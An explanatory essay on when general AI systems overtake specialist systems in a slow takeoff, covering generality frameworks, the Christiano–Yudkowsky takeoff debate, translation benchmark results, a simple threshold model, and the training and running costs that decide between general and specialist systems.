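# When general AI systems overtake specialist systems in a slow takeoff

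## General systems, specialist systems and what overtaking means

A specialist AI system, or narrow AI, is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. Stockfish, for example, only plays chess. A general AI system can perform many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The same ChatGPT model can draft a letter, debug a program and explain a tax rule. Until recently, the best system for almost any task was a specialist. A general system overtakes specialist systems at a task when it becomes a better choice for that task than the best specialist.

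Forecasts of AI's effects depend partly on when general systems overtake specialist systems in each field. The effects may be spread over many years if this happens one field at a time, or come late and close together if general systems stay behind in nearly every field and then overtake the specialists in those fields at about the same time.

### Degrees of generality

Few systems sit at either extreme. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality from G.0, for a system that can do no task in any domain, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. They put AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, at G.1 because its skill does not carry over even to closely related games. A Waymo driverless car gets G.2 because driving combines several related tasks, such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles. ChatGPT-3.5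 gets G.3 for working across domains that call on different abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools also gets G.3, although they rate it as more autonomous and better at complex goals. A scale of breadth alone therefore leaves out much of what makes one general system more useful than another.

Generality can also mean more than breadth. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described three versions of generality to the podcast host Daniel Filan (Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*): coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months. Ngo thinks these belong together because a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but variety, scarce data and long time spans all require a system that gets "more out of less".

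### Ngo's two approaches

Ngo had drawn a related distinction in 2020 between two ways of developing a capable system. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. Ngo compared this to electricity, a powerful general technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. The programs that mastered StarCraft, Dota and Go each learned this way, from enormous experience of a single game. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses earlier experience to handle new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict the next word of a text. Without further training, it achieved the best results of its day on several other language tasks.

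People are the other example. Evolution and childhood trained them on tasks quite unlike running a company or writing software, and people do those jobs by reusing what they learned.

Ngo argues that which of the two approaches works better depends mostly on data. The task-based approach should do well where training data are plentiful, and Ngo was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the other approach did. With the right data, it might even automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. A chief executive's job is harder to train for because each decision depends on the company, its rivals and the state of the world. No simulation captures all of that, and there are too few chief executives to learn from by trial and error. Ngo expected general systems to reach such jobs first, and doubted Eric Drexler's view that task-based methods would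 scale to superhuman performance across a range of complex tasks. If Ngo is right, specialist systems should stay ahead longest where data on the task itself are abundant.

Ngo acknowledged that the line between the approaches is blurred. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program for board games, trained by playing against itself and then faced human opponents with different styles. One can describe playing itself and playing humans as one task, or as two tasks with some generalisation between them.

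Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model that they train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, or further training on data for a particular task. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere fine-tuned a general model, Command A+, into a translator. Distillation trains a small, cheap model to imitate a larger one on chosen tasks. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, and it recurs with every use. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 25 billion at a time, so its inference cost is well below what its full size would suggest.

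Fine-tuning and distillation complicate the comparison because both can turn a general model into a specialist. Cohere's translator, for example, is a specialist system derived from a general model.

### Performance and generality as separate axes

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the "Levels of AGI" framework, which treats performance and generality as separate axes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

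| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on short essays and simple coding | none |
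| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

In 2023, there were narrow systems at every level up to superhuman, while the best chatbots were at the lowest level of general AI. AlphaFold could predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists, but it could do nothing else. The general column shows only the state of general models in 2023, and they have advanced a great deal since.

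Language models appear twice in the grid. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, and it may do much better on a few. This unevenness lets a general system overtake specialists on some tasks while it is still weak overall. A task's overtaking threshold is the level of general capability at which a general system passes the specialist on that task. The threshold is low if the specialist is a voice assistant from 2023 and very high if it is Stockfish.

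The generality axis has been harder to measure than to define. Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark, and left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must master. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a score based on ten cognitive domains, using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, where 100% would match a well-educated adult. Their profiles were "jagged", strong on knowledge and very weak on long-term memory, so a single percentage is a poor guide to performance on any particular task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still finds that existing efforts miss the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without an agreed scale of general capability, it is safer to date overtaking task by task.

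### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group, compares two definitions of its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines speed by how long the transition takes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines speed by economic growth. In a slow takeoff by his definition, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling.

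World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 2.8% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano claims that the world will pass through the 19% stage on the way to the 100% stage. The four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling, because if output doubled in a single year, it would also have doubled over the four years around it.

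*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports the reasoning behind a slow takeoff: whoever can build an impressive thing could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expects a fast takeoff, lasting between a few hours and a few years. He argues that nobody had a slightly worse nuclear bomb before the first one, and that the step from chimpanzees to humans brought mathematics and spaceships after hundreds of millions of years of modest gains. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

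If AI follows the path from chimpanzee to human, there will be some decades of interesting specialist systems before one general system suddenly surpasses them all. If Christiano is right, useful but imperfect general systems will come before stronger ones, and we would expect them to overtake specialists in some fields years before others.

The term "slow takeoff" can be misleading. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because in a gradual takeoff early AI systems feed resources back into AI development, so powerful AI may arrive sooner. Gradual technical progress also doesn't guarantee gradual growth in output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that if the AI-driven part of the economy starts small, total output may barely move until AI is nearly transformative.

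### Four meanings of overtaking

"The better choice" can mean a higher score on the task, a lower cost at acceptable quality, more total value over many tasks, or a larger share of use or revenue. A general system can overtake a specialist system at different dates on these measures. Translation is a convenient test because dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL were well established before general language models could compete with them.

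In 2024, a general model led the specialist systems in machine translation when people scored the output, but not when automatic metrics did. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports on an annual contest that covered 11 language pairs and included dedicated entries, online translation services and general models. Professional annotators marked the errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, was a winner in nine pairs, more than any other system. The automatic ranking had put a dedicated system, Unbabel-Tower70B, first in every pair. The organisers suspect this was because Unbabel's system used the same automatic metric to choose among its own candidate translations. The date at which general systems overtake specialist ones by score therefore depends on the scoring method.

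Overtaking on cost is separate from overtaking on quality. A buyer comparing costs sets a standard of quality and takes the cheapest system that meets it, so a better translator can still lose to an adequate one. In the 2026 Cohere paper, Kocmi and colleagues write that most language models reach top quality by reasoning at length before they answer, and that the delay and computation are prohibitive for production-level translation. Cohere therefore trained its translator to work without reasoning. Cohere has a product to promote, but the complaint is plausible for anyone with millions of pages to translate. General systems won on quality in 2024, but as of September 2026 it was still unsettled whether they had also won on cost for translation at that scale.

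Total value can point the other way, towards an earlier date. Suppose a buyer gives each task *i* a weight *w* for its importance, and the general and specialist systems score *g* and *s* on it, at total costs *C*(G) and *C*(S). With scores and costs in the same units, the general system overtakes when

Σ *wᵢgᵢ* − *C*(G) > Σ *wᵢsᵢ* − *C*(S).

A general system can satisfy this condition while *g* is still below *s* for translation, as one case in Cohere's own test results shows. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small general model, scored 79.5 for translation quality against 81.4 for DeepL. It led by 92.1 to 47.8 on following a supplied glossary, and by 95.1 to 64.5 on translating web pages and data files without breaking their format. DeepL was far ahead on long texts, by 56.5 to 19.4. A plain average of the four scores is 71.5 for Gemma and 62.6 for DeepL. For a publisher who cares only about translation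 quality and long texts, the averages are 49.5 for Gemma and 69.0 for DeepL, so that publisher should keep DeepL. The four scores are not really comparable with one another, and the glossary test puts the word list in the prompt, a format that suits language models. But the general system's lead in the plain average would grow if it also covered drafting and summarising, for which a translation service would score nothing.

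Share is the hardest of the four to put a date on. Most of the 28 participants in the 2024 contest used a language model, usually by fine-tuning it, and by 2026 the Cohere paper describes the field as having "almost fully transitioned" to such models. But this describes how researchers build translators, not what share of the world's translated words, or of customers' spending on them, goes to general systems. That share can lag behind quality for years where a service is built into a browser or a company's contracts, and it can run ahead of quality where people use whatever chatbot they already have open. It also depends on whether a fine-tuned translator counts as a general system because of its origins, which makes the general systems' share look large, or as a specialist because of its purpose, which moves much of that share back to the specialists.

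Christiano defines takeoff by economic output, and a system that wins a contest adds nothing to output until people use it. A forecast that dates AI's economic effects from test scores can therefore be early by however long it takes for the system to become cheap enough and be adopted.

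## Why a general system can be little used until it passes a threshold

People choose AI systems by comparing them, so a general system can improve for years without anyone choosing it. Suppose each of a hundred tasks has a specialist that scores 80, and a general system improves from 40 to 79 on all of them. Its score has almost doubled, but anyone who cares only about quality still has no reason to use it. When it reaches 81, it becomes the better choice for all hundred tasks.

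Specialist systems differ in quality, and a general system is better at some tasks than others, so it won't overtake them all at once. Use of the general system will rise more suddenly if the thresholds for overtaking them are close together or if its capability improves quickly.

### A model of the transition

A simple model makes this more precise. It is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions rather than estimates.

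Measure general capability in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose capability starts at *c*₀ and rises by *g* orders of magnitude a year, and that the thresholds of different tasks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*. After *t* years, the general system is ahead on this share of tasks:

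share(*t*) = Φ((*c*₀ + *gt* − *μ*) / *s*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. A tenth of the curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, and another tenth lies more than 1.28 above it. For the share of tasks overtaken to rise from 10% to 90%, capability therefore has to rise by 2.56*s*, which takes 2.56*s*/*g* years. At the same growth rate of *g* = 0.5, that is 5.1 years if *s* = 1 but 1.3 years if *s* = 0.25.

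On a single task, use of the general system jumps from none to all as its capability *c* passes the task's threshold *θ*. The users' gain, however, rises continuously from zero, because it is the amount by which the general system exceeds the specialist, or max(0, *c* − *θ*). The average gain across all tasks grows each year by *g* times the share of tasks already overtaken.

If *g* is 0.5 and capability starts two orders of magnitude below the mean threshold, the model gives these results, with the gain in orders of magnitude:

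| Year | Tasks overtaken, *s* = 1 | Average gain, *s* = 1 | Tasks overtaken, *s* = 0.25 | Average gain, *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.08 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.20 | 2% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.40 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.70 | 98% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 84% | 1.08 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 98% | 2.01 | 100% | 2.00 |

When the thresholds are close together, the general system goes from being used for 2% of tasks to 98% in two years. The benefit changes more gradually over that time, with its growth rate rising from almost zero to nearly the full 0.5 a year.

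Specialists improve too, which raises the thresholds. If they improve by 0.25 a year, the general system closes the distance at 0.25 a year instead of 0.5. The 5.1 years then double to just over ten, and the halfway point moves from year 4 to year 8. If specialists improve as fast as general systems, general systems never overtake them.

The model leaves out some things that would make use rise more gradually. Buyers have different needs and take time to switch. Many tasks also have no specialist system, because too few people need them to justify building one. For those tasks, a general system only has to be better than nothing, so it can find some users while it is still weak.

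There is no agreed scale of general capability on which to measure *s*. Tom Davidson's takeoff model requires a guess at a similar spread, and most other arguments about takeoff speed depend on some assumption about it, often unstated.

### Jumps in value

If users gain almost nothing by switching when a general system first overtakes specialist systems, a jump in its use need not matter much to the economy. Some arguments for a sudden takeoff amount to reasons why the gain from switching might start well above zero.

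Katja Grace's 2018 *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published by AI Impacts, counts an advance as a discontinuity if it lifts some measure of progress well above the past trend. It expresses the size of the jump in years of earlier progress. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. New software seldom causes such a jump, even though it is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but the player it replaces on each one was only slightly worse.

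A payoff threshold is a level of performance at which a technology's value jumps even though the technology improves smoothly. For example, boats get gradually better until one can reach the next island. Yudkowsky gives a modern example in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021): the first AlphaFold foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out a protein's shape.

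AI Impacts replies with an example about guns. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and would charge for it. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, since their explosive power per unit of mass jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump with it. The reply is reasonable where developers can see a threshold coming and spend money to reach it, but it is weaker for general AI if nobody knows where the threshold is.

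A single task can have a payoff threshold whatever the value of the spread *s*. But for the whole economy to jump, the payoffs on many tasks would have to jump at about the same level of capability.

According to the argument from uneven skills, a system can replace a person at a task only when it is adequate at every skill the task requires. By the time its weakest skill is adequate, its other skills may be far better than a person's. For example, a driverless car that is safe enough to go anywhere might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when such cars became common.

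AI Impacts replies that new kinds of system often replace old ones, but large jumps are rare. People also tend to adopt a technology in pieces. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so driverless cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. Some skills can't be adopted separately, though. A computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster. The thresholds for different tasks are close together if the same weakness, such as poor long-term memory, holds a general system back on nearly every task, and far apart if each task has a different obstacle.

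The human-competition threshold is a payoff threshold that would apply to AI in particular. In a world where people do most of the work, a system's value might rise from little to a great deal as it goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better. This requires human ability to fall within a narrow range, so that AI passes nearly everyone on nearly everything within a short time. AI Impacts doubts that the range is narrow, and points out that even against a single person, a machine's advantage varies by task. Chess and Go programs took many years to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best, which supports this doubt.

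### Horses and automobiles

Christiano accepts that new methods overtake old ones all the time. In his account, the methods that improve faster usually start off worse, then pass the slower ones, and progress is faster for a while afterward. Performance doesn't jump, because the old and new methods are about equal when they cross. Christiano roughly guesses that big jumps account for only about 10% of algorithmic progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. He allows for exceptions, such as a technology whose fixed cost is a significant percentage of world output and can't be traded against running costs.

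Critics answered with the example of horses. Breeders have made horses at least a quarter faster since the mid-nineteenth century, but cars and aircraft made that trend a useless guide for investors. Someone who projected it forward a century ago could have bought shares in makers of buggy whips. Christiano replied that cars displaced horses slowly, with many bad cars on the road well before there were good ones, though he said he did not know the history in detail. The critics thought the bad early cars strengthened their case, because cars had hardly any effect on the horse trade until they became good enough, and then they took it over.

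To some extent, one side is measuring how much users gain from a new technology, and the other is measuring how much suppliers of the old one lose. When a traveller bought the first car that was better than a horse, he gained little that day, but the whip maker still lost a customer.

The critics also argued that a method attracts little money or talent while it is worse than its rivals, so it has a lot of room to improve once people switch their resources to it. The simple model leaves this out, but including it would raise *g* just as the first tasks are overtaken. If *g* doubles from 0.5 to 1 when the general system has passed 10% of specialists, the system goes from 10% to 90% in 2.6 years instead of 5.1, even with the thresholds spread as widely as before. Overtaking can therefore be fast without closely spaced thresholds, provided the method was neglected until then. Large language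 models stopped being neglected years ago, so the argument better fits some obscure successor to them.

### Abilities that many tasks share

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has given a reason to expect closely spaced thresholds. He thinks people can quickly learn so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as absorbing culture. In his view, nearly every task requires these abilities at close to the human level, so AI that reaches that level will "suddenly" beat people at many tasks. Shah doesn't regard this as a sudden change in the AI itself. He dislikes measuring progress by the number of tasks on which AI is superhuman, because that number would barely rise until AI was nearly at the human level.

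Comparing AI with specialists instead of people, we can write the threshold for task *i* as

*θᵢ* = max(*A*, *bᵢ*),

where *A* is the capability at which the shared abilities are good enough and *bᵢ* is what the task requires apart from them. Suppose the *bᵢ* follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and *A* is one order of magnitude above their mean. Then 84% of tasks have exactly the same threshold, *A*. The general system overtakes no specialists before that point and 84% of them when it gets there.

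Shah's argument applies better when a general system is competing with people than when it is competing with specialist systems. People use shared abilities such as memory and common sense in almost every task, but Stockfish has neither, so a general system may not need them to compete with a specialist. In translation, for example, general models were already ahead of dedicated systems in 2024, although their long-term memory was still very poor.

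A stronger claim is that almost every real task requires full general intelligence. If so, getting a narrow system to do a task well enough to be valuable is seldom worth the effort, and early, partial general AI would not change the world much either. People would remain unimpressed until a fully general system arrived at a reasonable price, and then a great deal would change at once. In the model, *s* would be close to zero and the mean threshold would be very high.

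Taken literally, the claim is false, because AlphaFold and DeepL do useful work without general intelligence. It is more plausible for whole jobs, since an employer whose system does nine-tenths of an office manager's tasks might still need the manager for the rest. Even then, the employer can keep the manager and use the system for the nine-tenths, so the partial system still has value.

Specialist systems may also become much easier to build. In the late 1990s, setting up an online shop was a large project, and now anyone can open one in a few hours. If developers could assemble a specialist from ready-made parts for perception, planning and prediction, specialists would improve faster and cover more tasks, so general systems would take longer to overtake them.

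### The chimpanzee argument

The best-known evidence that many abilities can arrive together comes from human evolution. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recently restated it. Humans crossed some threshold to general intelligence with brains three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. AI might need only a model that is larger by the same factor, or it might need a different architecture and another decade. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to say where the threshold is.

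A factor of three or four is roughly half an order of magnitude, which takes about a year at *g* = 0.5. This counts only model size. Developers usually also train a larger model on more data, so the step in effective compute would be bigger.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives two reasons why evolution was not selecting for abilities as useful as science and technology. Evolution doesn't select for skills that will only matter many generations later. And human intelligence mainly helps groups, whereas selection acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture but that selection didn't particularly favour. Something that nobody is optimising can change very quickly. But AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so Christiano expects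 it to rise smoothly, and expects the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to have a decent fraction of the value of a human-level system.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which our ancestors needed. Yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could learn them all. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must make many domains learnable at once.

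Yudkowsky grants that progress should look different when developers are aiming for generality. GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, already had wide but shallow competence. But he sees no reason why shallow competence must transform the economy before someone finds the deep kind. He assumes that a small change in design can carry a system across many thresholds, while Christiano assumes that intermediate designs would already cross many of them if developers were trying to make those designs useful.

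In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo finds Christiano's answer plausible but far from fully convincing. The answer depends on two claims. Ngo gives a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems.

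Ngo gives three possible explanations for why animals lack advanced culture, with a probability for each. Culture might not be very useful to a species whose other mental skills are below the human level (40%), selection might not favour it directly (45%), or it might be too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). Christiano's argument depends on the explanation about selection. If culture is not much use until a species has other skills, the sudden rise had nothing to do with what evolution selected for, and AI could go through something similar.

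Ngo supports this with research on how animals pass skills to one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the expected length of the chain of learners is 1/(1 − *p*). That is 10 links at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. As copying steadily improves, the amount of culture that can accumulate therefore rises very steeply. Every task that depends on accumulated knowledge would have its threshold in the same narrow range of copying accuracy.

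Ngo points out that researchers can overlook something important for a long time. For example, the field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so an idea that arrives late may produce a larger jump than it would have earlier. Developers may also be unable to specify the skills they want. If they instead train on whatever is easy to measure and hope the result generalises, as happened with GPT-3, they are no longer optimising directly for usefulness.

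Shah defended Christiano with an example about learning mathematics. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra late will learn it quickly because of years of practice with physics. The physicist's ability in algebra jumps only because algebra was never the goal, while ability in physics has risen steadily. Shah thinks it matters that developers select AI systems for usefulness, even if they do it badly. Ngo answered that developers may spend long periods looking in the wrong direction.

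One reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and got a 15% chance that Christiano's answer holds. Ngo had still moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff, because such a narrow dispute leaves out most of what matters. Ngo also mentions, in Christiano's favour, that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, whereas people can fill in for whatever an AI system lacks. A partly general system can therefore be worth a lot, so the chimpanzee is a poor guide to its value.

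### A method that looks useless until late

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies the threshold mechanism to a method that nobody has invented yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every domain. He argues that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human brain, will become superintelligent instead. Large language models correspond to the specialist systems here, because they are the established systems that the new kind would have to overtake.

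Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not found and that language models lack.

A method with this core would look unimpressive for a long time. Language models gain a great deal of ability quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Few people would pay for it or notice it until it could do things that language models can't. Byrnes thinks nearly all the work would be done by then. He estimates that the rest would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and between zero and two years of calendar time. The *AI 2027*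 scenario allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

Byrnes also expects training to need about a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. A developer with such low costs would have little need for early revenue and might reach superintelligence before releasing a product. He guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years away.

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes but does not demonstrate a training method with a similar pattern. It would train very large networks unusually aggressively, and they would perform poorly "up until the end" before settling into a solution that generalises very well.

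In the model, going from 10% to 90% of tasks in two years requires *s*/*g* to be at most 0.78 years. If the new method improves by half an order of magnitude per year (*g* = 0.5), the standard deviation of the thresholds, *s*, would have to be below 0.4 orders of magnitude. If the thresholds were more spread out, the method would have to improve faster.

One objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method by now. Byrnes replies that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, was also still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He adds that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Another objection is that AI systems will find the method themselves, in which case it would arrive in a world that very capable general systems have already changed. Byrnes predicts that language models will only ever be a handy tool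 in the search, like a programming library. Even if that is wrong, he says he might not care, because he is concerned with what happens after the method is found.

People also disagree about whether anything is missing. A common argument that something is missing is that a teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, while a driverless car needs vastly more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) counters that those thirty hours only fine-tune some two decades of general training. Byrnes accepts that the comparison is unfair, but says his own argument rests on what AI still can't do. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), he still held that language models get most of their ability from imitation and less from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

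Researchers who copy the brain could have nothing that works until the copy is complete. Evolution is a reason to expect otherwise, because it improves a brain in small steps that each generally have to help, so the brain's method should consist of many parts that are useful separately. But even if every earlier version of something worked, a partial copy of the latest version may not. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, yet someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

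Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the most detailed reply to Byrnes. He expects the new method to work first in a weaker form, on huge clusters of computers, and expects developers to combine it with language models. In his view, someone with a large data centre would have a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming processor. Progress can also be slow even when a method's core is simple. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which still took many years to develop.

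Greenblatt estimates from AlphaZero's record at Go that moving from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, or 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. At *g* = 0.5, that increase would take three to five years, although a developer with spare data centres could achieve it much faster.

Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help, since a person who hears a baffling remark learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it. He offers Go as a better comparison, with language models as the older Go programs and the brain-like method as AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that the older programs were not much worse than good human players. If the comparison holds, language models will automate a substantial share of human work before the brain-like method overtakes them.

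## Training costs, running costs and the choice between general and specialist systems

A company pays once to train an AI system, but pays to run it with every use. General systems save on training because many tasks share one training run, while specialist systems save on running because a model that does only one task can be much smaller. Which is cheaper overall depends on how many tasks there are and how often each one comes up.

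### Sharing the cost of training

In 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett gave an example of how a general system can save on training costs. Suppose automating any one task, such as translation or driving, requires training a new system from scratch for $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and the others only once the economy had grown enough to pay for them. Now suppose a company can instead train a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 billion.

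For *N* tasks, separate specialists cost *N* × *F*(S), where *F*(S) is the cost of training one of them. The general model costs *F*(G) to train, plus an adaptation cost *A* for each task. The two bills are equal when

*N* = *F*(G) / (*F*(S) − *A*).

Barnett's figures give 999 / (1,000 − 1) = 1, so the general model costs no more than a specialist even for a single task. For 100 tasks, specialists cost $100 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations cost about $1.1 trillion.

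In Barnett's example, once the general model exists, a task has to be worth only $1 billion, rather than $1 trillion, to justify automating it. He therefore expected companies to go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything, although generality comes in degrees and this range might still cover five to ten orders of magnitude of training computation. He was criticizing the picture many readers took from Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence is a collection of AI services that companies train separately, and automation spreads slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

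Barnett's conclusion depends on cheap adaptation. If we change only the adaptation cost, the results are:

| Adaptation cost per task | Break-even number of tasks | Bill for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 | $1.1 trillion |
| $100 billion | 1.1 | $11 trillion |
| $500 billion | 2 | $51 trillion |
| $900 billion | 10 | $91 trillion |
| $990 billion | 100 | $100 trillion |

The break-even number stays low until adaptation costs almost as much as training from scratch. But the sudden wave of automation disappears at a much lower adaptation cost. If adaptation costs $500 billion per task, the general model is cheaper from the second task onwards, yet companies would automate tasks one at a time because they would have to raise that sum for each new one.

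The example also assumes that a specialist costs as much to train as a general model, but many cost far less. If each specialist costs $10 million to train, the general model costs $1 billion, and adapting it to each task costs $1 million, the general model breaks even at about 111 tasks.

Adaptation costs vary a lot in practice. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes two companies for which the cheap methods were not enough. Thomson Reuters began by lightly fine-tuning commercial models, which made them better at the target tasks but worse at others. It now takes a model that anyone can download, trains it further on company data, and then puts it through several more training stages. C3 AI, a business software company, uses an in-house programming system that does not appear in public training data. General models passed 11% of the company's coding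 tests when they could only look up the documentation. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that a thousand separate narrow networks would outperform one general system with the same data and total computation. Each narrow network would then get only a thousandth of the training computation, and any that need to understand language would have to learn it separately. The post's stronger argument is that a general system costs more to run because it has to pass every request through an enormous network, including parts the request doesn't need.

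### When a specialist pays for itself

Barnett also expected running costs to keep companies using specialist systems. After fine-tuning a general model for a task, a company will want to compress the model as far as possible without making it unacceptably worse. A chief executive's job may need all the generality available, but a model can probably translate well enough with far less computation.

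If each use, or call, costs *p*(G) with the general system and *p*(S) with the specialist, and the specialist costs *B* to build, it pays for itself after *n* calls when

*n* × (*p*(G) − *p*(S)) > *B*.

Suppose a company can pay 1 cent a call to use a general system, or spend $2 million to build a specialist that costs 0.1 cents a call. The specialist saves 0.9 cents a call, so the company breaks even after about 222 million calls. That takes about seven months at a million calls a day, or 61 years at ten thousand a day.

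This assumes that the general system's price stays the same. If it falls at a continuous rate *k* while the specialist's running cost stays fixed, the two are equal after *T* = ln(*p*(G)/*p*(S)) / *k* years, and the saving ends. To recover *B* by then, the company needs this many calls a year:

*B* / [(*p*(G) − *p*(S)) / *k* − *p*(S) × *T*]

If the price of the general system halves every year, the specialist's saving lasts 3.3 years and the company needs about 207 million calls a year to break even. If the price falls tenfold every year, the saving lasts one year and the company needs about 690 million calls in that year. In both cases, the specialist has to handle about 690 million calls before its advantage disappears, three times as many as when prices are constant, and it has less time to do so when the price falls faster.

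The specialist's running cost may fall too, since better chips and software help small models as well as large ones. If both prices halve every year, the specialist stays ten times cheaper, but the saving on each call also halves every year. The company then needs a little over 154 million calls a year. Even with that many calls, it could lose customers if a new general model does the task so much better that they stop caring about the price.

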